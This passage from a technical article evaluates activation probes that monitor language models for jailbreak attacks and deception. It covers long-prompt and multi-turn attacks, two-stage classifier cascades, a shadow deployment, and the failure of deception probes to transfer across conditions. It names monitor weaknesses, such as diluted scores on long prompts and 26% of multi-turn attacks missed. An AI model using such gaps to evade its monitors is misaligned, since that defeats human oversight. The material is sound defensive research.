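| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
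| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

The way a probe combines its scores across tokens can matter as much as the direction. Averaging over all tokens fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. A 500-token attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens contributes less than 0.1% of the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it solved the problem only when trained on long examples, which multiplied the training cost by 22. The researchers instead selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. It did nearly as well on long attacks after training only on shorter prompts.

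The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 9% of short attacks, although the training data included synthetic conversations. The training examples included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more data might help. The false-alarm rates in the last column are rough. They are all multiples of 1/61, so they probably come from just 61 conversations.

Kramár and colleagues also used two thresholds instead of one, and sent requests with scores between the two to a language model to classify. With about 8% of requests going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

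Anthropic's system has a similar second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads the activations of all layers at once and scores the reply as the model writes it. Each activation can include information from earlier in the conversation, so the probe can flag an answer that would look innocent without the question. The researchers smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual word doesn't set off an alarm. In tests on recorded attacks, probes that used fewer layers did worse.

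The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic for a month starting in December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores real requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. This is much better evidence about ordinary use than a benchmark. The evidence about very long attacks is weaker, because the researchers cut conversations to 20,000 tokens in their tests on recorded attacks.

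Neither laboratory's main experiments test the effect of changing only the system prompt. Anthropic's production traffic probably included many system prompts, but an overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate under one of them. If a customer with 0.1% of the traffic had 30% of its requests wrongly flagged, that would add only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. A developer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate separately for each system prompt.

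### Retest after every change

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a guideline that organisations should recalibrate monitoring thresholds regularly and after major system changes. For a probe, an edited system prompt, an updated template file or a new default reasoning setting can be a major change, even if the model's weights stay the same.

The quickest test is to rerun the stored harmless prompts and count how many exceed the threshold. In 156 comparisons at different layers, this count flagged 94% of the cases where Shire and Kim found that the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. It also flagged 11% of the other cases. A rule based on a drop in AUROC flagged 2% of the cases with these large changes in the false-alarm rate.

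Testing only on harmless prompts misses a change that affects only harmful ones. Suppose an update leaves the average probe score for harmless prompts at 1 but lowers the average for harmful prompts from 3 to 1.6. The false-alarm rate stays at 2.3%, but the probe now catches only 21% of harmful requests. Testing an update therefore also requires a stored set of labelled harmful prompts and, for a steering vector, a fixed set of requests for comparing steered answers. Running the new version in shadow first, without showing its output to users, gives time to find a problem before it affects them.

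### What a failed transfer leaves open

When a direction fails to transfer, the model may still represent the concept along another direction, as it did in Jayabahu's experiments, or at another layer or a later token. A native probe can test this. If that probe also fails, the activations may still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

It also doesn't rule out a shared direction. In the worked example, the old direction's AUROC falls to 0.80 under prompt B, but the midway direction reaches 0.99 both under prompt B and without a system prompt. Extraction under one condition finds a direction that works under that condition, but the method doesn't select for directions that also work under other conditions.

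Kumar goes further and concludes that no universal deception probe is possible. In the 27B model, his probe for instructed false answers had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play deception and 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's apparent beliefs. Using the best layer for each target didn't improve transfer on average. But he trained each probe on one kind of deception, so his results don't show how well a probe trained on all three would do.

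He also argues that deception can't be a single direction because the first principal component of the activations gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. That component is the direction in which activations vary most, which may have little to do with deception. His linear probe also projects activations onto a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

A fairer test for a shared direction is to train one probe on several conditions together and apply it to conditions it hasn't seen. If that probe fails at every layer even with plenty of varied data, while probes trained on those unseen conditions succeed, a developer has good reason to use separate probes.
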